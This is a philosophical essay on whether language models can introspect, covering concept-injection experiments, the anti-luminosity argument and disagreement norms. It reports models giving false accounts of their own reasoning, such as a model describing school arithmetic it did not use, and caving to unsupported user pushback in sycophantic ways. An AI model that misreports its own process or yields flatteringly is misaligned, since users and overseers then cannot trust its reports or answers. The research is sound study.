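Language models produce fluent statements about themselves, partly because they learn from text in which people describe their own minds. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) therefore propose a strict standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Under this standard, a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because a third party with enough computing power could copy the whole model and study it.

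Song and colleagues applied this standard to a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Other researchers had counted it as introspection when a model correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Song and colleagues compare this to a man who learns that he has a fever by reading a thermometer that someone else used on him while he slept. They asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. This is a hard test because the software applies the temperature after the network has computed how likely each word is, so the network may contain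 little trace of it.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested self-access using something certainly internal to a model, the probability it assigns to a sentence. They took pairs of sentences with a small difference that makes one of them ungrammatical. For each of 21 openly available models, they computed which sentence the model assigned a higher probability and by how much. They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model has self-access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

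But a better match would not be enough to show self-access. Suppose a woman predicts her own taste in music better than a stranger's. She may be consulting her feelings, or she may be assuming that everyone shares her taste, an assumption that works best when she is predicting herself. We could separate these explanations by asking her to predict the taste of an identical twin who shares nearly all her preferences. If she does equally well for her twin, her success with herself gives no reason to think she has special access to her own mind. The same is true of a model that predicts itself better than it predicts a very different model.

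Two language models can be much more alike than two people. Song and colleagues tested 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. They found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Once they controlled for similarity, though, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result.

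The models answered the grammar questions accurately, so they had not misunderstood them. One could still object that the questions were about good English, not the model's own probabilities, so a model might have access to those probabilities and correctly ignore them when answering. The researchers also accept that larger commercial models might do better.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own behaviour. They typically asked a model what the second character of its answer to some prompt would be. The trained models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same record of their behaviour did. Song and colleagues reply that Binder's team did not control for similarity between models beyond this shared training. A model might also gain its advantage by working through the task as it would if it really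 received the prompt. A person can do something similar when she predicts her vote by imagining herself in the voting booth. This gives her useful self-knowledge without requiring her to observe any state she is already in.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites another result that supports self-access in models, that training a model to explain itself takes significantly less data than training it to explain another model. This too could be because a model is more similar to itself than to other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems fair.

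### Models' explanations of their answers

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's models adds 36 and 59. The model used two parallel pathways, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit, and combined them to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

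The model's explanation resembles the shoppers' in describing how someone could plausibly have reached the result. But the shoppers were people applying a theory about people to themselves. The model calculates differently from people, yet it gave an account that fits human arithmetic, which it had presumably learned from human text. Such a theory may be systematically wrong about a model even if it is roughly right about people.

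Models can show an effect like the stocking effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models then tended to favour the first option in new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned this pattern.

One result is much more favourable to models. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to make choices by giving randomly generated weights to different features of the options. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the models could then state these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and that further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from a general theory of how people choose.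 The models seem to have succeeded at a task close to the one that Nisbett and Bellows's participants failed.

However, training had built these weights into the models. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a choice as it happens. A man may know that he always overvalues location when he looks at flats, yet be unable to observe himself doing it today. Such knowledge would help an agent follow Faria's norm, which concerns dispositions, but it would help less with the Suez Canal question, where the model has to know what produced one particular answer.

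### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tried a more direct method. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept the word stands for. He could then add this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, multiplied by a number to set the injection's strength.

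In the prompt, researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its "mind", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to give a coherent answer that claimed a detection and named the right concept, before using the word in any other way. Without the last condition, a model that noticed it kept mentioning the ocean could infer that someone had injected "ocean", just as anyone reading the transcript could.

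Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials across 50 concepts. None of the commercially released models that Lindsey tested, including Opus 4.1, claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Some unreleased variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms.

The 20 percent figure comes from the most favourable settings, a moderately strong injection about two thirds of the way through the network. When the injection was weak, the model usually denied that anything was there. When it was very strong, the model talked about the injected concept, such as poetry, instead of answering the question. At strengths in between, the model sometimes denied detecting a thought but mentioned the concept anyway, for example by adding that the ocean remained calm. The wording of the question also mattered. When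 Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of positive answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

Injections did not increase yes answers when Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. This is evidence against the explanation that injections make a model more likely to answer yes to anything.

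Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked a model for the first word that came to mind after reading a sentence, but forced its answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards had no similar effect. Since the conversation up to that question was the same with or without the injection, the model's response must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. This is some of the best evidence that a model can use information about itself that a reader of the transcript lacks. It also shows that a model's account of what it intended can be wrong.

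### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model gave any false alarms in a few dozen control trials. At the best layer, Qwen detected 54 percent of injections and Llama 32 percent, not counting incoherent answers. But neither model named the right concept more than about 14 percent of the time at any layer.

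The wrong guesses depended little on the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably detecting what it is, and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who invent explanations for their own behaviour.

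Even when Qwen reported an injection, a single "yes" was little evidence that it had detected one. At many layers, it was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16 percent of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these other claims, so a real effect seems to remain at some layers.

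Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically, rather than interference in general. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had detected injections fairly well, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these trials as injections too. Even when they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into them.

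They accept that injection experiments pass the test of privileged access by design, since nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But they deny that this is enough for introspection in the strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own states *as* its own. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number was too high would detect injections very well without representing any state as its own.

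Disagreement norms may not require a model to have introspection in the strong sense. If a model had a reliable internal signal that its answer was a guess, it could use that signal to decide when to yield, however simple the mechanism. But the signal in these experiments responds to both injected concepts and odd prompts, so it is too unspecific to distinguish a remembered date from an invented one.

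Models may fail to report some injections even when their networks carry a signal of them. Lederman and Mahowald found that when the two large models denied any injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in control trials, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes work that traced detection in another model to a similar mechanism, in which features that respond to evidence of an injection switch off others that produce "no" by default. A model's denials are therefore poor evidence about what its network contains.

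### How people and models compare

People have access to a wider range of their own states than language models do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually recognise without watching their own behaviour. The evidence for self-access in models covers a few narrow tasks, and some of it depends on special training. Both people and models give confident but inaccurate accounts of how they reached a judgment, so the gap between them looks much smaller for the grounds of a belief than for sensations.

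The reliability of people's and models' self-access is harder to compare. Opus 4.1's 20 percent success rate came from an artificial task at the best settings, and Nisbett and Wilson chose cases in which they expected people to fail. Neither result estimates how often people or models know their own states in ordinary life. On a related measure, Lindsey cites findings that the probabilities larger models assign to their answers can match fairly well how often those answers are right. The studies of open models also show that a small change of prompt or layer can greatly alter a model's apparent self-access. People's reports also depend on how a question is worded, but someone with a toothache can generally report it whatever the wording.

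People and models also seem to learn about their own states in different ways. People explain their choices with theories about people, but recognise pain or hunger in some other way, which philosophers still dispute. Models rely on what they have learned from human text, on facts about themselves stored during training, and at least sometimes on internal signals that something is out of place. The choice blindness and forced-word experiments show how hard these ways are to compare. People accepted most swapped photographs, whereas models usually disowned a random word, but it is much easier to notice "bread" in answer to an unrelated sentence than a face swapped for a similar one.

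None of these studies gives people and models the same task. Researchers could give both the job applicant's file, then compare the people with human observers and the models with near-identical copies of themselves. People have no near-identical copies, so the strictest test of a model's self-access has no exact human equivalent. There also seems to be no published experiment on the question raised by the Suez case. In such an experiment, people and models would say whether a correct answer came from memory or a lucky guess, and outsiders with the same public evidence would try to judge this more accurately.

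## Whether the anti-luminosity argument covers language models

Nobody seems to have published work applying the anti-luminosity argument to language models. Srinivasan's version assumes that the condition comes and goes gradually, that the subject tends to believe the same thing in very similar cases, and that knowledge is subject to a safety requirement. Williamson's version replaces the second assumption with limited powers of discrimination. For a language model, the hardest point to settle is whether it has beliefs at all.

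### Gradual change and limited discrimination

Researchers can change a model's activations a little at a time. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), researchers added an internal pattern associated with answering yes, at seven strengths, to language models giving verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect". On average, the log odds of a "correct" verdict rose by about 2.4 per unit of strength, while random patterns had almost no effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that, in a simplified model, the response to such a pattern follows a smooth S-shaped curve.

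This smoothness supports an assumption about models like the one Srinivasan makes about people. A model with a 60 percent chance of answering yes in one state will normally have very nearly the same chance after a tiny change to one internal pattern.

Models also have limited powers of discrimination. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which injection was stronger. When the concept was injected at one early layer, the model was right 83 percent of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, but less often for 3 and 5. At later layers it did no better than chance.

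The conditions that matter in a disagreement can change gradually too. As a model trains on more texts that date the opening of the Suez Canal to 1869, its answer can slowly go from being a lucky guess to being reliable.

### Whether models believe anything

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, denies that language models have beliefs. He argues that they learn to mimic human thought without thinking and don't understand the language they produce. He finds them more like thermometers than liars, because a liar has beliefs about what he is saying. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, allows that we may credit chatbots with knowledge because they often answer correctly. But he argues that they don't base their conversation on this knowledge, and that more training of the same kind would not change this.

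Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models have internal representations of the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board to it. The researchers could still work out from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. This is good evidence that a system trained only to predict the next item in a sequence can do more than imitate the sequences it has seen.

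Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about belief, because they think it also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They contrast their approach with that of Cappelen and Dever, who argued in 2025 that models have beliefs because they can answer questions and make suggestions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that because people ordinarily ascribe beliefs to chatbots, there is some reason to accept that chatbots have beliefs, though other evidence could defeat that reason. It recommends more caution about consciousness, which is a more demanding notion than belief.

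Experiments have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for conditions of this kind. They could reliably change a model's behaviour by changing its activations along directions that track truth, but they found the representations only moderately coherent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that ascribing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction for predicting what they do, but concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that models believe anything.

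The two sides differ mainly over how much belief requires. If it requires a kind of understanding that learning to predict text can't produce, Pritchard is right. If it requires only an internal state that carries information and guides behaviour fairly consistently, some models probably have beliefs, though unstable ones. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's do, and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

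The dispute over whether models have beliefs matters less for luminosity than one might expect. Most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief. If they are right and models believe nothing, models know nothing, and no condition that a model is ever in can be luminous to it. We need Williamson's step-by-step argument only if models have beliefs.

Some philosophers use a less demanding notion of knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can acquire tacit knowledge, roughly a single underlying state that explains many related answers. People have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules they cannot state. A model with only tacit knowledge could easily know something without being able to tell that it did.

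### Safety without belief

The argument also requires safety, meaning that a belief could not easily have been wrong, and a high success rate does not guarantee this. Pritchard gives the example of a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He argues that generative AI is likewise an unsafe source of information, so people cannot gain knowledge by trusting it, however often it is accurate. If he is right, the "trust" clause of the Knowledge Disagreement Norm never applies to a user who disagrees with a model.

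Someone who doubts that models believe or know anything can restate the anti-luminosity argument in terms of outputs. A report is *output-safe* if it is true in every sufficiently similar case in which the model gives it. Suppose a model is only just in some condition and correctly reports being in it. In a very similar case, it is not in the condition but still has a fair chance of giving the same report. The original report is then true but not output-safe. A model with this tendency therefore cannot give an output-safe report every time it is in the condition.

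This version assumes so little that it also applies to a smoke alarm. It implies nothing about what a model ought to believe or whether anyone could blame the model. But it matters to a designer who wants a model to stick to its answer only when the answer is well grounded, because sometimes the answer will be well grounded and the model will be unable to report that safely.

The version about outputs also avoids much of the dispute over confidence-safety, in which luminists such as Berker see no harm in being *almost* confident enough to believe something false. Chatbots usually choose each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the network computes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 40 percent when the true answer is no, it will answer wrongly in about 40 runs out of 100, so its near-beliefs, if we can call them that, regularly become false reports. If the software always selects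 the most probable word instead, this no longer happens and Berker's objection applies again.

It is less clear what a model's *confidence* would be. One candidate is the probability it assigns to its answer. Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* describes another from decision theory, the probabilities that would make sense of an agent's choices. Williamson instead means reliance on a claim, so an experiment on models would have to measure whether they use the claim in later steps of a task.

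### Which cases are similar enough

Safety depends on what happens in sufficiently similar cases, and for a model at least three things could count as a similar case: another sample, a reworded prompt or a slightly altered internal state.

**Another sample** from the same prompt is the closest case, because only the random numbers differ. The canal opened in 1869 in every such case, so the errors that count are samples that give a different year. But a network typically gives every possible word at least a tiny probability, so hardly any answer would be safe if every possible sample counted. Srinivasan discusses a similar problem in which Hanna comes to believe something despite an extremely low chance that she would, and suggests that Hanna may have no disposition to believe it in similar circumstances. Likewise, a one-in-a-billion answer may not reflect a model's dispositions. If 3 samples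 out of 100 give 1867, the error is harder to dismiss, and Pritchard's parachute example suggests that it could make the other 97 answers unsafe.

**A reworded prompt** seems an obvious choice of similar case, since a person who knows when the canal opened can answer the question when it is worded in many different ways. Models are more sensitive than people to the text around a question. In one experiment in *Latent Introspection*, Llama-3.3-70B classified trials with and without an injection correctly 75.2 percent of the time. When the researchers added a document favourable to the idea of introspection, its accuracy fell to 37.9 percent, largely because it claimed to detect an injection in 97 percent of the trials without one. Adding a document changes more than the wording, so it is debatable whether the two prompts are similar enough for the argument to apply.

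Srinivasan holds that if someone has no disposition to believe the same thing in two situations, that is part of what makes the situations dissimilar. This is reasonable for people but too lenient for models. Whenever a rewording completely changed a model's answer, we could say that the two prompts were not similar and not count the change against the model. It seems better to count two prompts as similar if a competent user would read them as the same question.

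**A slightly altered internal state** is the closest match to Cold Morning, because it changes the very condition the model is supposed to report.

### A Cold Morning for a model

The following series is an invented example, and nobody seems to have run it. The closest experiment, by Hahami and colleagues, uses only a few widely spaced strengths.

Take one model, one concept and one layer. Run the same prompt 4,001 times, numbered 0 to 4,000, and raise the strength of the injected concept by 0.001 each time, from 0 to 4. Let us stipulate that the concept is "present" at a strength of 1 or more. To teach the model what this means, the prompt can include sample sentences with injections on either side of the boundary, correctly labelled. In every run, ask whether the concept is present in a further sentence. The premises are then:

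- **Luminosity:** If the concept is present in a run, the model knows in that run that it is present.
- **Margin for error:** If the model knows in a run that the concept is present, it is also present in the run before, where it is 0.001 weaker.
- **End points:** The concept is present in run 4,000 and absent in run 0.

If we start at run 4,000 and work downwards, the first two premises imply after 3,001 rounds that the concept is present in run 999. It isn't, because its strength there is 0.999. So if the margin premise is true, there is a run in which the concept is present but the model does not know it.

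The series could test the assumption about dispositions that supports the margin premise. Suppose the model answers yes in half of its samples at run 1,000. If its log odds changed at about the rate in the experiment on verdicts, 2.4 per unit of strength, the probability of a yes at run 999 would be about 49.94 percent. The model would be almost exactly as likely to report the concept just below the boundary, where the report is false. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model, so they would not need an enormous number of samples to detect such a small difference. Srinivasan had to rely on general knowledge of how people form beliefs.

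However, a yes answer might have little to do with the injection. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, its accuracy at the first layer appeared to rise from 59.5 percent at strength 1 to 97.3 percent at strength 5. But the same injections pushed it towards yes on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At strength 5 the two shifts were almost identical, at 3.19 and 3.22 in log odds. The series would therefore need a control question at every step. Lindsey's tests of Claude Opus 4.1 found no general shift towards yes, so this problem may not affect every model.

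The injection strength at which a model starts to answer yes would not show how well it can tell whether an injection is present. A cautious witness and a rash one may see equally well but differ in how readily they identify a suspect. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates language models' ability to discriminate from their readiness to answer yes, and shifts that readiness by changing their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a model as aware of injections only if it reports them more often when they occur than when they don't.

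Another difficulty is that a prompt asking about the injected concept, such as the ocean, will itself activate that concept, even at injection strength 0. So the series has to concern the amount *added* by the injection. A series about whether the model represents the ocean at all would fall under one of Williamson's exceptions, a condition that someone can consider only while being in it.

The far end of the series also differs from Cold Morning, because the woman is surest that she feels cold when she is freezing, whereas a very strong injection can make a model incoherent. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), a model's answers to a check on its induced state changed steadily with the strength of the injection, but only 72 to 77 percent of its outputs were usable at the highest strength. Lindsey found that a model can fail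 to notice some concepts at strengths at which it detects others, so experimenters would have to find the range that works for each concept separately.

Whatever its results, the series could not show that knowledge requires safety, that a yes expresses a belief, or that neighbouring runs are similar enough to matter. It also could not fully test luminosity. If the model answered no while the concept was present, it would have failed to report the concept, but it might have succeeded with more time to reason. The woman in Cold Morning does everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, and it is unclear what would count as a model doing everything it can.

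### Exact states and perfect monitors

An engineer might object that a computer's states are discrete. Each activation is one of a finite set of numbers, so a machine could in principle detect exactly when it crosses a boundary.

The anti-luminosity argument does not require continuity, so discreteness alone does not exempt language models from it. Cold Morning is a series of separate moments, and Williamson's dial has only 60 positions. Srinivasan also allows the condition to have a sharp border, such as 100 units of a sensation. On this argument, a subject with exactly 100 units still does not know that the condition holds if she would be inclined to make the same judgment at 99.

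The objection has some force if the *report* jumps at the same point as the condition. Srinivasan accepts that such a jump would restore luminosity but thinks it unlikely in people. Engineers, however, build digital circuits to behave as if they jump between states. A short program could read the strength of an injection and print "present" whenever it was 1 or more, with no tendency to give the wrong answer near the boundary. If we count the program's reports as the system's knowledge, the condition is luminous to the system, and even transparent, since the program reports absence just as exactly.

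Srinivasan sets aside imaginary creatures with perfect self-access because they are not like us. This reason is weaker for models, since designers can change what models are like. The anti-luminosity argument therefore covers only those artificial systems whose reports vary smoothly near the boundary.

Even a perfect monitor could detect only conditions that engineers can define in terms of the model's internal state, and being well grounded is probably not one of them. Two models in the same internal state could both answer 1869, one having learned the date from accurate records and the other from a forger who happened to choose the right year. For a reliabilist, only the first answer is well grounded, but a program that reads only the internal state could not tell the models apart. An internalist could reply that both answers are equally justified, in which case a monitor might be possible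 if someone could define justification in terms of a network's activations. The monitor may also be unable to detect whether it is still reliable, since its reliability can decline gradually as engineers update the model.

Current models are far from having a perfect monitor, though training can improve their monitoring a great deal. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injections and tested them on concepts absent from their training. The best model detected 95.5 percent of the injections, named the right concept in 71.2 percent of cases, and gave no false alarms on clean inputs. Luminosity would require it to succeed in every case. The trained models were more easily influenced by injections than the originals, so detecting interference did not help them resist it.

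Without such training, a model can fail to report a condition that strongly affects it. In one experiment from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern associated with pain into Llama-3.1-8B while it worked on 30 tasks. The injection changed about 83 percent of its answers, but the model named the condition in only 0.3 percent of trials. The anti-luminosity argument doesn't explain a failure of this size, because it predicts ignorance only near a boundary.

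## Whether a shared limit makes the models' lack of access ordinary

If Williamson and Srinivasan are right, nobody can always tell what a disagreement norm requires, but people still have to respond when someone disagrees with them. One could infer that a language model's poor access to its own states is an instance of the same problem rather than a special defect. No philosopher seems to have published the inference in this form. Agolli's *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) comes closest, but it is about whether an AI agent should drop every conclusion it judges unjustified.

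### The shared-predicament argument

The inference has five steps:

1. No agent is always in a position to know the facts that decide what a disagreement norm requires of it.
2. Disagreement norms apply to people all the same, and others reasonably rely on people to follow them.
3. So if an agent is not always in a position to know these facts, that alone neither exempts it from a norm nor disqualifies it from being relied on to follow one.
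4. A language model's lack of access consists in not always being in a position to know these facts.
5. So a language model's lack of access does not by itself exempt or disqualify it.

Step 1 applies the anti-luminosity conclusion to norms. Anyone who thinks a norm must always be able to guide the people it binds will reject step 2, but would then have to give up every norm.

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion. A sundial is never in a position to know anything, but it is exempt from disagreement norms because it has no beliefs to revise. If language models also have no beliefs, they are exempt from norms of belief too, whatever their access to their own states.

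### "Not always" and "seldom"

Step 4 is the weak point because "not always able to know" is a much weaker claim than "seldom able to know". Someone who misses one train a year has a very different problem from someone who misses every train, even though neither always catches the train.

Philosophers' wording can hide the difference. Johnson, in *Disjunctive Luminosity*, glosses the claim that mental states are not luminous as the claim that we are "generally unable to know" we are in them. This is accurate if it means that people cannot always know, but Williamson's argument does not support the stronger claim that they usually cannot.

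Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, explains how much self-knowledge the argument leaves intact. He separates authority, which is being right in one's beliefs about one's own mind, from availability, which is being able to know what is going on in it. When the woman in Cold Morning feels cold but is not in a position to know it, she may suspend judgment, so she could go through life without a false belief about her sensations. Merlo also thinks that some mental state or other can always be available to her, even if no particular state is available whenever it occurs. She does have to give up access to her most specific conditions.

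By contrast, the model that added 36 and 59 and then described the method taught in schools gave a false account of how it got the answer. That is a failure of authority, which the anti-luminosity argument gives no reason to expect. People who explained their choice of stockings in psychological experiments failed in the same way, so the comparison with people may still hold for the grounds of a belief. But the support for it then comes from those experiments rather than from Williamson's argument.

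A toy model with invented numbers makes the objection more exact. Suppose answers are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how well grounded they are, and those at 50 or above count as well grounded. An agent cannot know that its answer is well grounded if the answer lies within *m* points of 50. The well-grounded answers cover 50 points, so the share of them that the agent cannot know to be well grounded is *m*/50.

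| Margin *m* | Well-grounded answers the agent cannot recognise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those from 50 to 51 | 2% |
| 20 | Those from 50 to 70 | 40% |
| 50 | All of them | 100% |

Being well grounded is not luminous for any of these agents, so none of them can always tell when a rule like "hold to well-grounded answers" requires it to hold firm. But an agent with a margin of 1 can tell nearly every time, while an agent with a margin of 50 never can.

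The even spread matters too. Suppose the margin is 20, and 80 percent of the well-grounded answers lie between 90 and 100, with the rest spread evenly from 50 to 90. The agent then fails to recognise 10 percent of them. If 80 percent lie between 50 and 60 instead, with the rest spread evenly from 60 to 100, it fails to recognise 85 percent. Disputes may well cluster near the boundary, since people argue more about hard questions than easy ones. Agolli makes the related point that an agent's self-assessment can be reliable in general but unreliable when it conflicts with the agent's conclusions.

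The objection weakens only part of the shared-predicament argument. Srinivasan holds that a rule can apply to people who are never in a position to know what it requires, as in her example of the lottery ticket and the Ferrari. If she is right, a wide margin does not exempt anyone from a norm. But whether anyone should rely on an agent to follow the norm depends heavily on the margin. A hospital can reasonably trust a nurse who occasionally can't tell whether she has read a chart properly, but it should not trust one who never can. The argument therefore gives some support to the claim that models with poor access are still bound by the norm, but hardly any to the claim that we can still rely on them to follow it.

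### A user who says "you are wrong"

In another version of the Suez Canal question, the user gives no date or reason and just writes "you are wrong". Both models have answered 1869, but one knows the date and the other guessed correctly.

Under the Knowledge Disagreement Norm (KDN), the model that knows the date should keep its answer, if a stranger's unsupported denial does not destroy that knowledge. The lucky model does not know the date and would not come to know it by trusting the user, who is mistaken. It should therefore suspend judgment, for instance by offering 1869 as a guess for the user to check. Switching to another year would violate KDN in both cases.

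Under Faria's prescriptive norm, the verdict depends on the disposition behind the answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions like this one, knowing 70 of the answers and guessing the other 30, and users dispute them all. If it holds to every answer, 70 percent of the answers it holds to are knowledge. Suppose it could instead hold only to answers that stay the same when it considers the question in several ways, and that 65 of the known answers and 5 of the guesses pass this check. About 93 percent of the answers it holds to would then be knowledge.

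Lasonen-Aarnio judges a disposition by comparing it with the others the agent could have had. By this standard, holding firm on every answer is a bad disposition for a model that could have been selective. If we read Faria's norm this way, a model with this disposition, like the mathematician who ignores her senior colleagues, should not hold firm even when it knows that the canal opened in 1869. A selective model should hold firm when its answer passes the check, whether it knows the date or has guessed, although by Faria's evaluative norm the guess is not a good belief to hold.

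KDN clearly distinguishes the two Suez cases, but a model with poor access to its own states may not be able to apply it. Although Faria's norm sometimes permits a lucky guess, engineers can test how a model's disposition performs across many questions without first establishing what the model knows about itself.

### What models do under pushback

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied when language models change their answers. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and took the probability it gave its chosen answer as its confidence. They then showed it an answer attributed to another language model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50 to 100 percent. They had invented the second model, so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely.

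The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the first answer was either visible to the model or hidden. With six levels of accuracy, this made 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each. It changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice opposed the first answer, the figures were 85.0 and 39.2 percent.

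Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although the answer gave the model no new information about the city. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, it no longer affected whether the model changed its mind. So the model favoured answers that the prompt presented as its own, not just any answer on the page.

The model also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose it is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to about 63 percent, by the formula for Ana and Ben. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. A fall 2.58 times as large as it should be would take the model from 80 percent to about 37 percent, so it would change its answer.

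An ideal reasoner in this task would keep its answer whenever its confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence below which the model switched more than half the time, again with its answer hidden:

| Adviser's accuracy | Where an ideal reasoner would start to switch | Where the model started to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
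| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When there are two options, an adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should make no difference. Yet the model usually gave up answers it was 70 percent confident in.

A user who writes "are you sure?" gives a model even less information than this adviser did. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested the effect of such a challenge on four small open models with multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a reply of limited length, and Lee read its final answer from the probabilities it gave to the four options.

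Lee counted how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, could write at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 percent of its right answers but corrected 43.2 percent of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. That amounts to about 90 right answers lost and 147 gained per 1,000 questions.

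*Not One Belief* (2026) found less benefit from objections without content, which made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. The findings may conflict partly because some models could write more than others before answering.

A model's words don't reliably show whether it has yielded. When OLMo-2 7B, another of Lee's models, gave full replies to questions from one test, it opened 80 percent of them with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7 percent of its right answers. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, found a similar mismatch in 32,340 responses from 14 models. The models validated the user in 85 percent of responses and maintained their original claim in 65 percent, so they must have done both in at least half of the responses.

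In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues and by Lee, every trial ended with a choice between options, so the models had no way to suspend judgment. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a model would comply with KDN after a lucky guess. They also used small or fairly old models, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Failures of access and failures of disposition

A model may yield wrongly because it cannot tell that its answer is well grounded, or because it responds badly to information it has. Better access to its own states would help only in the first case.

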